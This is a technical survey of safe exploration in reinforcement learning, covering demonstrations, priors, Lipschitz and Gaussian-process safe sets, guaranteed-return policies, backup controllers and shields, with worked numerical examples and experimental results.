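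Abbeel and Ng argue from experience that policies without deliberate exploration are safer. They had tried many dozens of such policies on their own helicopter, and none had deliberately jerked it back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the helicopter's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. The crash supports their view, but it also shows that gathering knowledge for an agent can cause accidents.

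The later paper *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) considers an agent whose goal is to match an expert. With unlimited demonstrations, the agent could copy the expert exactly without exploring. But if it has only a few, it cannot accurately estimate the transition probabilities even in states the expert might reach, so it needs exploration to learn them efficiently. Avoiding exploration, the safest option, is therefore available mainly to agents with many demonstrations.

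### Starting from recorded data

A newer approach trains a policy on recorded data, without contact with the real system, and then improves it through online learning. The records can include mediocre or failed attempts as well as good demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this is "not a loophole around safety", because the policy must meet the safety requirements of a live system as soon as it starts collecting new data. Its designers also cannot easily check it beforehand, since estimates of a policy's performance from old data alone are often unreliable.

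Such a policy can also be too cautious to learn. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, trained a policy on recorded data, then continued training it with a standard online method that limits a safety cost. In one simulated task, the cost stayed far below its limit, but the reward barely improved, and the agent did worse than one trained from scratch. The offline training had deliberately assigned high costs to actions missing from the data, while most of the recorded actions had a cost of zero. The agent therefore kept to familiar actions even when better ones were available.

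Chen and colleagues' solution, Marvel, re-estimates rewards and costs from the same data before online learning starts, and adjusts the penalty for costs more quickly during learning. They found that the new estimates were too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which they regard as helpful because it encourages exploration. This optimism may speed up learning, but the original caution also kept the agent close to behaviour with a good record. In their experiments, Marvel reached high rewards within the cost limit after a few online updates. That limit applies to a sum of costs, so individual accidents could still have occurred.

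In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) counted individual failures, which they defined as anything that would require a person to step in, such as breaking an object or pushing it out of reach. They trained robot arms on demonstrations and then let them learn online. Before each action, a learned model predicted whether the robot was likely to fail within the next few steps. If the risk was too high, a separate policy trained on examples of recovery chose the action instead.

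The simulated robot still failed often. Over a million steps of online learning, it had an average of:

- 951 failed episodes when pushing a puck inside a boundary
- 879 when knocking a ball into a goal
- 3,393 when pushing a fragile object around a wall
- 1,915 when pushing an object past a vase

The protection reduced failures by 43.6 per cent on average compared with the same kind of learning without it. On a real robot arm, which practised three tasks for 50 episodes each, it reduced failures by 73.1 per cent, and performance also improved. These are large reductions, but an agent that breaks hundreds or thousands of objects is not safe where one failure is too many.

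The counts also leave out the failures that had to be caused beforehand to make the protection possible. To train the prediction model in simulation, Li and colleagues ran the initial policy with added noise and collected between 20,000 and 200,000 steps from runs that failed. For the real robot, a person steered the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to encounter. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, these records show what lies beyond the safe behaviour.

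### Knowledge from earlier tasks

Karimpanal and colleagues tried to do without a safe teacher. They assume that the agent has already learned several tasks in the same environment, such as reaching different places in a building. The tasks differ only in their rewards, so an action that is bad in all of them, such as walking into a wall, is probably bad in the next one too.

For each earlier task, the agent has estimated the return from each action in each state. The method calculates how much worse each action is than the best one available and looks for actions that are consistently much worse across all the tasks. It uses these to learn a prior, which gives low ratings to actions to avoid. When the agent later explores a new task and picks a random action with a below-average rating, it rejects the action with probability ρ, which the authors set to 0.95, and draws another.

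They derive a formula for the benefit. If a state has A actions, of which U are unsafe, and the prior recognises an unsafe action with probability C, the agent's rate of unsafe exploratory actions, relative to ordinary random exploration, is

1 − ρ(AC − U)/(A − U).

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and a prior that is right 90 per cent of the time, the rate falls to about 18 per cent of its original value. Even a perfect prior would leave 5 per cent, because the agent ignores the warnings one time in twenty. ρ is kept below 1 so that the agent can still try every action and its learning method is sure to converge. This parameter therefore involves the same conflict between safety and complete learning. The definition of "unsafe" is also weak, since it means only that an action's rating is below the average for its state.

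In a grid world with four known destinations, agents with the prior hit fewer obstacles on the way to a fifth destination than the same agents without it. The prior also reduced accidents in two other simulated environments. In one of these, a method with direct access to a measure of safety violations was much safer still, but it learned the task poorly.

The old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one after some obstacles were added to or removed from the grid. But when most of the obstacles were shifted two squares up and to the right, it was slightly worse than starting with no prior, because the agent would receive warnings about places where the obstacles used to be.

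### Where the knowledge comes from

The agents in these experiments had learned their earlier tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning. In one environment, the agent trained on four source tasks for 2,000 episodes each, and it started by choosing all its actions at random. It had to discover the hazards by running into them. The prior it learned this way made the new task safer, but the comparison of accidents on the new task does not include those earlier accidents.

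The other methods raise the same question of where the knowledge came from. The designer of a controller that never crashes knew what to avoid, and a pilot who demonstrates safe flight learned to fly safely from an instructor or from experience. Knowledge of a danger cannot always come from someone else. At some point, somebody must have had an accident or worked out the danger in another way.

This regress does not refute the claim that an agent needs external knowledge, because knowledge gained from one helicopter's crash is still external to the next helicopter. The exchange can even be worthwhile, since if the record of one crash prevents a similar crash on each of 1,000 later helicopters, the total falls from 1,001 crashes to one. But the record comes too late to protect the first helicopter or anyone it hit.

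The first accident can also happen where it does little damage. An engineer can find out how much strain a rotor head withstands by breaking one on a test bench. Similarly, in one of Li and colleagues' real-robot tasks, the arm pushed an object that was only assumed to be fragile. The robot could hit the wall with the object and produce a useful record of a failure without breaking anything valuable.

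Harmless tests can substitute for the real danger only if they resemble it closely enough, and somebody has to know that they do. For a chemical plant, a small-scale test may reveal which mixtures explode but miss a danger that appears only at full size. If no harmless test reproduces a danger and no existing theory predicts it, demonstrations cannot provide the missing knowledge, because nobody has it yet.

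## Models of the environment and assumptions of smoothness

An agent can sometimes tell that an action is safe before anyone has tried it. A rover that has climbed a gentle slope without slipping will probably manage the next metre too, because the ground usually steepens gradually. This reasoning abandons premise 2, since the agent can now learn about other states from what it observes in one. The agent needs two pieces of prior knowledge: a safe starting point and a smoothness assumption, which limits how much safety can change between nearby states.

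### Expanding a safe set

Suppose an agent at position 0 on a line can measure how safe its current position is. A value of 0 or more is safe, and a lower value means an accident. The agent measures 1.0 at the start, and its designer has told it that safety changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Within two units, the value can drop by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so it stays at or above 0. The agent can therefore safely go anywhere from −2 to 2 after measuring only one point.

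In general, let r(s′) be the safety measured in state s′, h the threshold, d(s, s′) the distance between two states and L the largest possible change per unit of distance. State s is then certain to be safe if

r(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant.

The agent now walks to the edge of its safe set, at position 2, and measures again. If it gets 0.8, it can go another 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 units, so the safe set extends to 3.6. If it gets 0.1, it gains only 0.2 units. If it gets 0, the expansion stops there, even if the ground beyond is safe.

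If the positions between 4 and 5 are unsafe but everything from 5 to 10 is safe, the agent will never reach the far side. Any measurement that certified a position beyond the gap would also certify the unsafe positions in it, since they are closer, and this can't happen if L is correct. On a plane, the agent might find a way around the gap, but it still can't reach a safe region with danger on all sides, so it will not find the best policy if that policy lies in such a region.

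The method also needs a measurement that declines before anything goes wrong. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, point out that when an experiment wrecks its equipment, researchers may learn only that it crossed a limit, not by how much. This is not a problem if measurements taken in safe states show how close the limit is. But if the only signal is whether the helicopter has crashed, every safe state looks equally safe, and the agent has nothing to extrapolate from.

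### Gaussian processes

Real measurements contain noise, so the agent cannot treat them as exact. Sui and colleagues addressed this in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best settings of a system, such as a drone's controller, while trying never to test an unsafe one. According to Kim and colleagues, the algorithm replaces the measured value r(s′) with the lower end of a confidence interval. In the example on the line, a measurement of 0.8 that could be off by 0.3 counts as 0.5, so the safe set extends to 3.0 instead of 3.6.

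The confidence intervals come from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Values at closer points are usually more strongly correlated. The process then gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including those the agent has never visited, and updates both after each measurement.

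For example, suppose the designer expects values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent measures exactly 1.0 where it stands. For a neighbouring state with a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the estimate, is about 0.03, just above the threshold of 0. For a state farther away with a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the lower bound is −0.4 and the agent should not go there yet.

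Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended this method to MDPs. SafeOpt can test any setting in its safe set at any time, but a robot has to travel to the state it wants to measure, and it may not be able to get back. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not how safe each state is. For the t-th measurement, the confidence interval for state s is

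μₜ₋₁(s) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(s),

where βₜ determines the width. The algorithm keeps only the part of the interval that is consistent with all earlier intervals, so the safe set never shrinks. If lₜ(s) and uₜ(s) are the lower and upper ends of what remains, SafeMDP repeats these steps:

1. It finds all states s for which lₜ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in the current safe set.
2. From these, it adds to the safe set only states that the agent can reach in one step and from which it can return without leaving the states found in step 1.
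3. It looks for safe states where a result as good as uₜ would certify at least one new state. It picks the one with the widest interval, sends the agent there by the shortest safe route and takes a measurement.

The algorithm stops when no such state is left or when the intervals of all such states are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is safe. With the same probability, the agent finds every state it can safely reach at accuracy ε after a finite number of measurements. The safety guarantee holds throughout learning, which is necessary in a high-risk environment.

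The proof needs the interval width

βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ).

Here B is an upper bound on how irregular the safety function is, in a sense that depends on the kernel, and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide about the function. A kernel that allows safety to change rapidly makes γₜ larger, so the agent must be more careful and take more measurements.

The designer must therefore supply a safe starting set, the threshold, the kernel, B, L, a bound on the noise and a complete map of where each action leads. Turchetta and colleagues write that keeping every visited state safe without prior knowledge is "an impossible task", for instance if safety can change abruptly. Their theorem shows how far an agent can get with such knowledge.

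A test of SafeMDP used a terrain model of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe slope. When the algorithm did not require the rover to be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. When the algorithm kept that requirement but had no safety threshold, the rover crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe slope. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe slope.

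However, the theorem does not cover this test. With a δ of 5 per cent, the factor 300 log³(t/δ) is about 8,000 at the first measurement. If γ₁ were 1, the confidence interval would extend about 90 standard deviations in each direction, and the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 instead, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. Even if the Gaussian process is correct, the true value then lies below the lower bound about 8 per cent of the time. They explain that they chose this β for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and effective. Such tuning is possible in simulation, but a bad setting could destroy a real rover before anyone corrects it.

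### A way back

SafeMDP took the idea of a guaranteed return from Moldovan and Abbeel, whose agent has a harder problem because it does not know for certain where its actions lead. Instead, it has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible set of transition probabilities. Their requirement that a recalled agent can get back with probability at least δ means that some return policy π must satisfy

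E[P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π)] ≥ δ,

where s₀ is the starting state, S_T is the state the agent is in when the recall comes at a random time T, and E is the average over the belief and over the ways the exploration might go.

The same return policy has to work across the possible environments. Suppose the agent is considering a path into a valley and knows that there is a way out. In half of the environments it considers possible, the way out is on the left, and in the other half it is straight ahead. Each environment has a return policy, but the agent does not know which one to use, so it should stay out of the valley.

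Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe actions is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Safety is then a property of the whole policy. For example, crossing thin ice once may be an acceptable risk, but crossing it a hundred times is not, even though the action is the same each time.

This makes safe policies hard to find. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy is safe at a given level is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof uses 3SAT, a classic problem about logical formulas. Each formula is made up of clauses, and a clause is true if at least one of its three parts is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

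The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a route home. Each clause becomes a junction with three gates, and a gate is open if the corresponding part of the clause is true. The agent does not know which variables are true and considers every combination equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination opens a gate at every junction, which happens exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether a safe policy exists could therefore solve any 3SAT problem. A formula with just 30 variables has more than a billion combinations.

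Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the problem with a stricter test that is quick to compute. They replace the uncertain environment with its average and subtract a penalty for every uncertain step. If a move in their grid world succeeds with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the agent is sure of the outcome. The result is never higher than the true probability of returning, so every policy that passes is safe under the agent's belief, but the test also rejects some safe policies. In one example, the estimated probability of failure was twice the true value.

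They also tried the method on a terrain model of Mars, covering two square kilometres, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the map:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 7,680 |
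| 90 per cent | 12,660 |
| 70 per cent | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the cautious rovers, the ones that accepted more risk learned more. When the required probability of safety was 100 per cent, the rover could not explore.

The rover's belief came from satellite measurements of the same terrain, and the rover could measure the height of places before driving there. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that learning about states before visiting them is critical for safety. Turchetta and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's definition addresses safety in each step, not jointly over all steps, so small risks can still add up. The settings in Turchetta and colleagues' own Mars test have the same limit.

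### Better and worse priors

The guarantee of a safe return depends on the quality of the belief behind it. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested how much this quality matters in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to cross a narrow bridge in a 20-by-20 grid. It could move in four directions or stay where it was, but 4 per cent of the time it slipped and took one of the other four actions instead. It could see which states within two steps were unsafe, so even the least informed agent had some help.

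The agents started with different priors for where each action leads, which work like records of imaginary past attempts. The uninformative prior contains one attempt for each of the five possible results. The weak prior contains 12 attempts with the intended result and one for each of the other four, so the chance of slipping in each direction is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. The accurate prior contains 96 attempts with the intended result and one for each of the others, which gives the correct chance of 1 per cent.

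An agent permits an action only if it is sufficiently confident that the risk of entering an unsafe state within two steps is below a limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one that seems least risky. Averaged over ten agents, the results were as follows:

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Episodes ending in an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33 per cent | 500 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1 per cent | 1,500 | 417.9 |
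| Weak | 33 per cent | 500 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 1 per cent | 500 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1 per cent | 500 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33 per cent | 500 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 990.5 |

Surprisingly, the agent with the accurate prior was less safe than the agent with the weak prior at the same risk limit. Mitta and colleagues explain that the agent with the accurate prior correctly judged the risk of walking right beside an unsafe state to be about 1 per cent, and therefore acceptable. The agent with the weak prior overestimated the risk and kept one step farther away. The agent with the accurate prior did what its designers had asked, but repeatedly taking a 1 per cent risk eventually leads to accidents. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.33 per cent, this agent was almost as safe as the one with the weak prior and crossed the bridge more often.

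With the uninformative prior, the agent had an accident in 28 per cent of episodes under the strict risk limit of 1 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent under the looser limit of 33 per cent. Under the strict limit, the agent rated every action too risky as soon as it saw an unsafe state, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, it then rated that action the safest and kept choosing it. One agent chose to stay beside the danger and remained there until it slipped.

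A pessimistic prior does not always help either. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior and a limit of 1 per cent crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, down from 384.6, and its accidents rose to 14.5. They suggest that the limit may have been too low. An overly cautious prior can therefore protect an agent in one task but keep it from completing a slightly different one.

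### How far the safe zone can grow

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) determine how far an agent can expand its safe set in environments without randomness. Their agent has an uncertain model, which lists all the next states the agent considers possible for each state and action. From this model, the agent computes a feasible zone, which is the set of states and actions from which it can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the listed outcomes occurs.

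The zone and the model depend on each other. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, but better data lets it rule out more outcomes, which enlarges the zone. The algorithm, called SEE, computes the largest zone for the current model, explores it, removes every outcome that the data and the Lipschitz constant rule out, and repeats. Yang and colleagues say it has reached an equilibrium when neither the zone nor the model changes any more.

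They prove that the zone can grow only if the agent rules out some outcome outside it. All new data come from inside the zone, so it could never expand if those data had no bearing on what lies outside, which is premise 2 in reverse. They conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity. The connection between inside and outside can also take forms other than a Lipschitz constant. If an agent knows the equations of a pendulum but not its mass, it can work out the mass from small swings and use it to predict large ones.

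SEE needs the following at the start:

- a rule that says which states are unacceptable
- a list of possible outcomes for every state and action that always includes the true one
- enough certainty in at least one region to give a feasible zone that isn't empty
- a number at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant of the environment.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the system can start in any state, and they write that safe exploration is "almost impossible" without any model.

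In three small simulated tasks, the agent never violated a constraint. When controlling the acceleration of a point on a line, it found the entire zone that would be feasible with perfect knowledge. It found about 52 per cent of the corresponding zone with a pendulum and about 96 per cent with a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle. The shortfall with the pendulum may be because removing every impossible outcome is too slow, so the practical algorithm removes only those it can identify quickly. This makes it more cautious than necessary but not less safe.

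In the first task, a small difference in starting knowledge determined whether the agent found all of the feasible zone or almost none of it. Yang and colleagues gave the agent the exact model in a small region around the resting point. When this region had a radius of 2 for states and 1 for actions, the agent eventually found the whole zone. When both radii were 1, it found only 0.44 per cent of the zone, and with no known region it found 0.04 per cent.

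### Smoothness in the policy

The limit on safety's rate of change can also apply to the agent's own behaviour. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for language models that learn from people's judgments, aiming to make the model's responses more helpful while keeping their average harmlessness above one or more thresholds. A policy here is a setting of the model's adjustable parameters, and exploring means trying slightly different settings.

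ZO-LBPG first has evaluators judge whether responses from the current policy are acceptable, and uses the answers to estimate the policy's safety margins, meaning its distance from each limit. It then changes the parameters slightly in random directions, and evaluators compare the new responses with the old ones. These comparisons are used to estimate which changes make the responses more helpful or more harmful. The objective contains the logarithm of each safety margin, which falls steeply as the margin approaches zero and so pushes the policy away from the limit. No single update may use up more than half of the estimated margin.

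At the start, the method requires:

- a strictly safe policy, for instance an already fine-tuned model that meets every limit with room to spare
- constants that bound how fast the policy's probabilities can change with its parameters
- the exact relation between how good a response is and how likely an evaluator is to approve it
- a guarantee that near any limit, some change in the parameters improves all the endangered margins at once
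- control over the random numbers used to generate responses, so that old and new responses differ as little as possible.

Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within the limits during training, including those the method tries only to compare responses. But the required number of human judgments grows quickly. If ε is the permitted loss of helpfulness compared with the best safe policy, one part of the bound on that number grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies that part by 256.

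ZO-LBPG was tested on a frozen language model of about three billion parameters, with only eight additional parameters trained. In three runs of 300 iterations each, it never went below the harmlessness limit, and its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A rival method that guarantees safety only on average over training reached 2.94, but an estimated 43.5 per cent of its policies violated the limit.

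The evaluators in this test were simulated and judged answers by the same formula that the method assumes, which real people might not do. The limits also apply to average harmlessness, so a policy can meet them and still occasionally give a dangerous answer. The guarantee is therefore not enough where even one such answer is unacceptable.

ZO-LBPG does have an advantage over methods that need a Lipschitz constant for the environment, since nobody can calculate one for, say, the surface of Mars. It instead uses constants that describe how fast the policy changes with its parameters. These depend on how the designers built the policy, and the designers can calculate them for several common types of policy.

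### When the constant is wrong

The main objection to safe-set expansion is that the designer rarely knows the smoothness constant. If the true limit in the example on the line is 1.0 per unit instead of 0.5, safety could fall to 0 at position 1 and to −1 at position 2, but the agent would classify both positions as safe. Its calculation would be correct and the theorem would still be true, but the guarantee would not apply because the assumed limit was too low.

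Taking small steps helps only if safety declines gradually. If the agent measures a value of 0.5 at position 0.5, where its constant implies at least 0.75, the constant must be wrong and the agent can stop. At a cliff, no measurement contradicts the constant until the accident happens. Mitta and colleagues make a similar objection to the 2012 method of García and Fernández, which assumes that nearby states are about equally safe.

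Choosing a very large constant avoids this problem but may prevent the agent from exploring at all. If the states on the line are one unit apart and the agent uses a constant of 1.2, it can certify only 0.83 units in each direction from its first measurement of 1.0, so it cannot move to the next state.

Yang and colleagues found the same effect experimentally. In the first task, the true constant is 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the agent still found the whole feasible zone, but with 2.00, about 16 per cent too high, it found only 1.08 per cent of it. In the pendulum task, raising the constant from 3 to 4 reduced the share found from 52 per cent to under 9 per cent. In these tasks, the range between an unsafe estimate and a useless one can be very narrow.

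They recommend starting with an estimate of the constant that is too high and lowering it until the agent can explore a reasonable area, but never below the true value. However, the agent gets no signal when the estimate falls below the true value. A larger feasible zone looks like success whether the new estimate is realistic or too low.

Second, they suggest estimating the constant from recorded data, using a statistical method they attribute to Wood and colleagues. The method draws pairs of recorded transitions and divides the difference between each pair's outcomes by the distance between their starting points. It keeps the largest ratio, repeats the procedure many times and fits a probability distribution to these maxima. The estimate is the upper end of the fitted distribution. This improves on taking the largest ratio in the data because the estimate can be higher.

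Estimating the constant from records replaces the assumption about the constant with assumptions about the data. The records must represent the steepest parts of the environment, and the maxima must follow the fitted type of distribution. Suppose all the records on the line come from positions between −2 and 2, where safety changes by at most 0.2 per unit, and the method estimates the constant at about 0.2. If the agent measures 1.0 at position 2, it will consider everything up to position 7 safe, even if there is a cliff at 3. Data from the safe region can show that a constant is too low, but not that it is high enough for places nobody has measured. To get records from the steep region, somebody must have gone there or used a simulator that is steep in the same places.

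Yang and colleagues also argue that a wrong model can still be safe if its worst case is at least as bad as what would really happen, since the agent then stays inside the true safe zone. This is a weaker requirement than a correct model, and an engineer may well be able to meet it by adding a generous margin for wind or friction. But to know that the margin is large enough, the engineer has to know something about the worst wind the helicopter will encounter.

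## Backup policies that take over in doubtful states

An engineer who can't predict the effect of every new action may still know a reliable way out of trouble. For example, a driver who has never taken a certain bend at speed can still trust the brakes. A backup policy is a policy that the designer trusts to keep the agent safe or return it to safety. An agent can explore with one by repeating three steps:

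1. The learner proposes an action.
2. A test predicts whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup policy takes control.

If the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy works, and the test is always right, every action the test allows leads to another state from which the backup works. The agent therefore always has a safe choice, and the learner can propose any action, even a random one, without causing an accident.

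To use a backup policy, the designer must know in advance a policy that works from every state in which it may receive control, and a test that triggers the switch to it early enough.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The backup policy is to brake fully, which takes 5 metres per second off the speed every second. From speed v, with deceleration b, the car needs a distance of

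v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. The learner chooses an action every half second. If the wall is 50 metres away and the learner proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 40 metres from the wall at the next decision, which is just enough. If it proposes to accelerate by 4 metres per second every second, the car will be 39.5 metres away and travelling at 22 metres per second, when it would need 48.4 metres to stop. The test should therefore permit the first action and reject the second.

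At 40 metres, only full braking passes the test, so the backup policy must take over by then. If it takes over half a second later, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second. No damage has occurred at 40 metres, so a test that checks only for present damage would trigger the handover too late.

The test also fails if its figures are wrong. On a wet road, the brakes may achieve only half the deceleration, so the car would need 80 metres to stop. If the handover happens 40 metres from the wall, the car then hits it at about 14 metres per second. Brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond add another 4 metres to the stopping distance.

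### Learning the test

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues developed a method of this kind for industrial plants. They call a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. It is critical if some policy can guarantee avoiding one, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. At 20 metres per second, the car is in a supercritical state less than 40 metres from the wall and in a critical state at exactly 40 metres.

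The agent has to start in a safe state and must never enter a supercritical one. Hans and colleagues write that in practice a designer can hardly specify in advance a test for whether an action is safe, so their agent learns one, called the safety function. For each action it tries, the agent records the lowest reward it observes while following the backup policy afterward. It uses these records to estimate the lowest reward to expect after actions it has not yet tried. This works only if the estimates are accurate for new states and actions, so the method needs a form of smoothness as well as a backup policy.

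Many plants already have a basic controller that can serve as the backup policy if it is safe. Otherwise, the agent learns one from recorded data. Ordinary reinforcement learning would be unsuitable for this because it maximises the sum of rewards. A sequence with rewards of 10, 10 and −5 has a higher sum than one with three rewards of 1, but if τ is −1, it ends in a fatal transition. Hans and colleagues instead maximise the worst reward still to come:

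Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a, and the first minimum covers every state s′ that might follow. By this measure, the first sequence is worth −5 and the second is worth 1.

The agent expands the explored area one level at a time. The starting state has level 0, any new state the agent reaches by exploring from a level-0 state has level 1, and so on. A new state that it discovers while the backup policy is in control gets the same level as the state before it. The agent tries every action that seems safe at one level before it moves to the next.

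Hans and colleagues tested this on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause humming in the combustion chamber, which damages the turbine if it becomes too strong. At each step, the agent can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h then changes to

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5),

where f′ is the new fuel level. Strong humming therefore grows when the fuel level is above 0.5 and fades when it is below.

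The danger is hard to see from the current reward. Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 1.0. A step into this state earns a reward of about 3.2, while the best policy averages 1.166. But even if the agent lowers the fuel at every step from then on, the humming grows by factors of 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and so on, and reaches about 9.8 by the time the fuel level falls to 0.5. The reward there is about −2.8, below the threshold of −1, so the original state was already supercritical.

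In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple rule that raised the fuel when it was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. In another, the agent learned its backup policy from a teacher's record of 324 transitions. In both experiments, the agent explored much of the state space without a fatal transition. One learning method found the optimal policy from the data of either experiment.

These are good results, but the simulation had only two state variables, three actions and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate the error of the safety function. Without such an estimate, it is unclear how much margin the agent should leave.

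### Shields computed from a model

If the designer has a model of the environment, a computer can calculate the test before the agent takes its first action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call the result a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer supplies safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real system can do.

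One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent's task is to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the agent does not know.

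The computer treats this as a game in which the environment can make any move that the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. It starts with all the states that break no rule and removes those in which every action could lead out of the set. It repeats this until no more states need to be removed. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states. Each of these states has at least one permitted action, so the calculation also provides the backup policy.

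The tank's shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second for three seconds and nothing flows out, which brings the level from 93 to 99. The shield also keeps at least 4 litres in the tank, since the level may fall by 3 litres before a valve that has just closed can open again.

A shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace a dangerous action after the learner chooses it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay active after training, because the final policy may still contain dangerous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks a rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead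 to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

They tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded agents broke no safety rules, and in most tasks they learned faster. In the driving task, the agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training. But in the grid worlds the model was exact, so those results do not show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

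A leak in the tank would be an example. If 3 litres escape every second, a tank holding 4 litres runs dry in under two seconds, but the shield still permits the agent to keep the valve closed for three seconds. Once the water level contradicts the model, the shield permits every action, because it counts any such contradiction as a win for the agent. The proof does not need to cover these cases, but the owner of a real tank would want an alarm or a shutdown instead.

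The model does not have to be exact. The tank's model gives ranges for inflow and outflow, and *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* uses interval estimates of how the agent moves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers environments whose transition probabilities are uncertain, and proves that its shield meets the safety requirement even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities the model allows.

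Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model. They argue that this need is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state, because there would otherwise be no way to know which actions are allowed. García and Fernández, whose survey they cite, make essentially the same claim.

### Backups from simulators and recorded data

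For a robot with many joints, a designer may have neither a trusted controller nor a model simple enough to compute a shield from. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead train the backup policy, either on recorded data or in a simulator that differs somewhat from the real system. This policy, which they call a policy prior, has to be pessimistic, meaning that it stays safe even if the data or the simulator are somewhat wrong. With recorded data, they penalise the policy for entering situations that the data cover poorly. With a simulator, they vary physical properties such as friction or the length of a pole, and penalise actions whose results differ widely between the variants.

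Their algorithm, SOOPER, measures safety by a cost that the agent incurs at each step, for example when it hits an obstacle. The expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d. At step t, the learner's action goes ahead only if

C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where C is the cost so far in the episode, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the backup policy from then on. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already spent 4. Leaving discounting aside, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7. Once the backup policy has taken over, it stays in control until the end of the episode.

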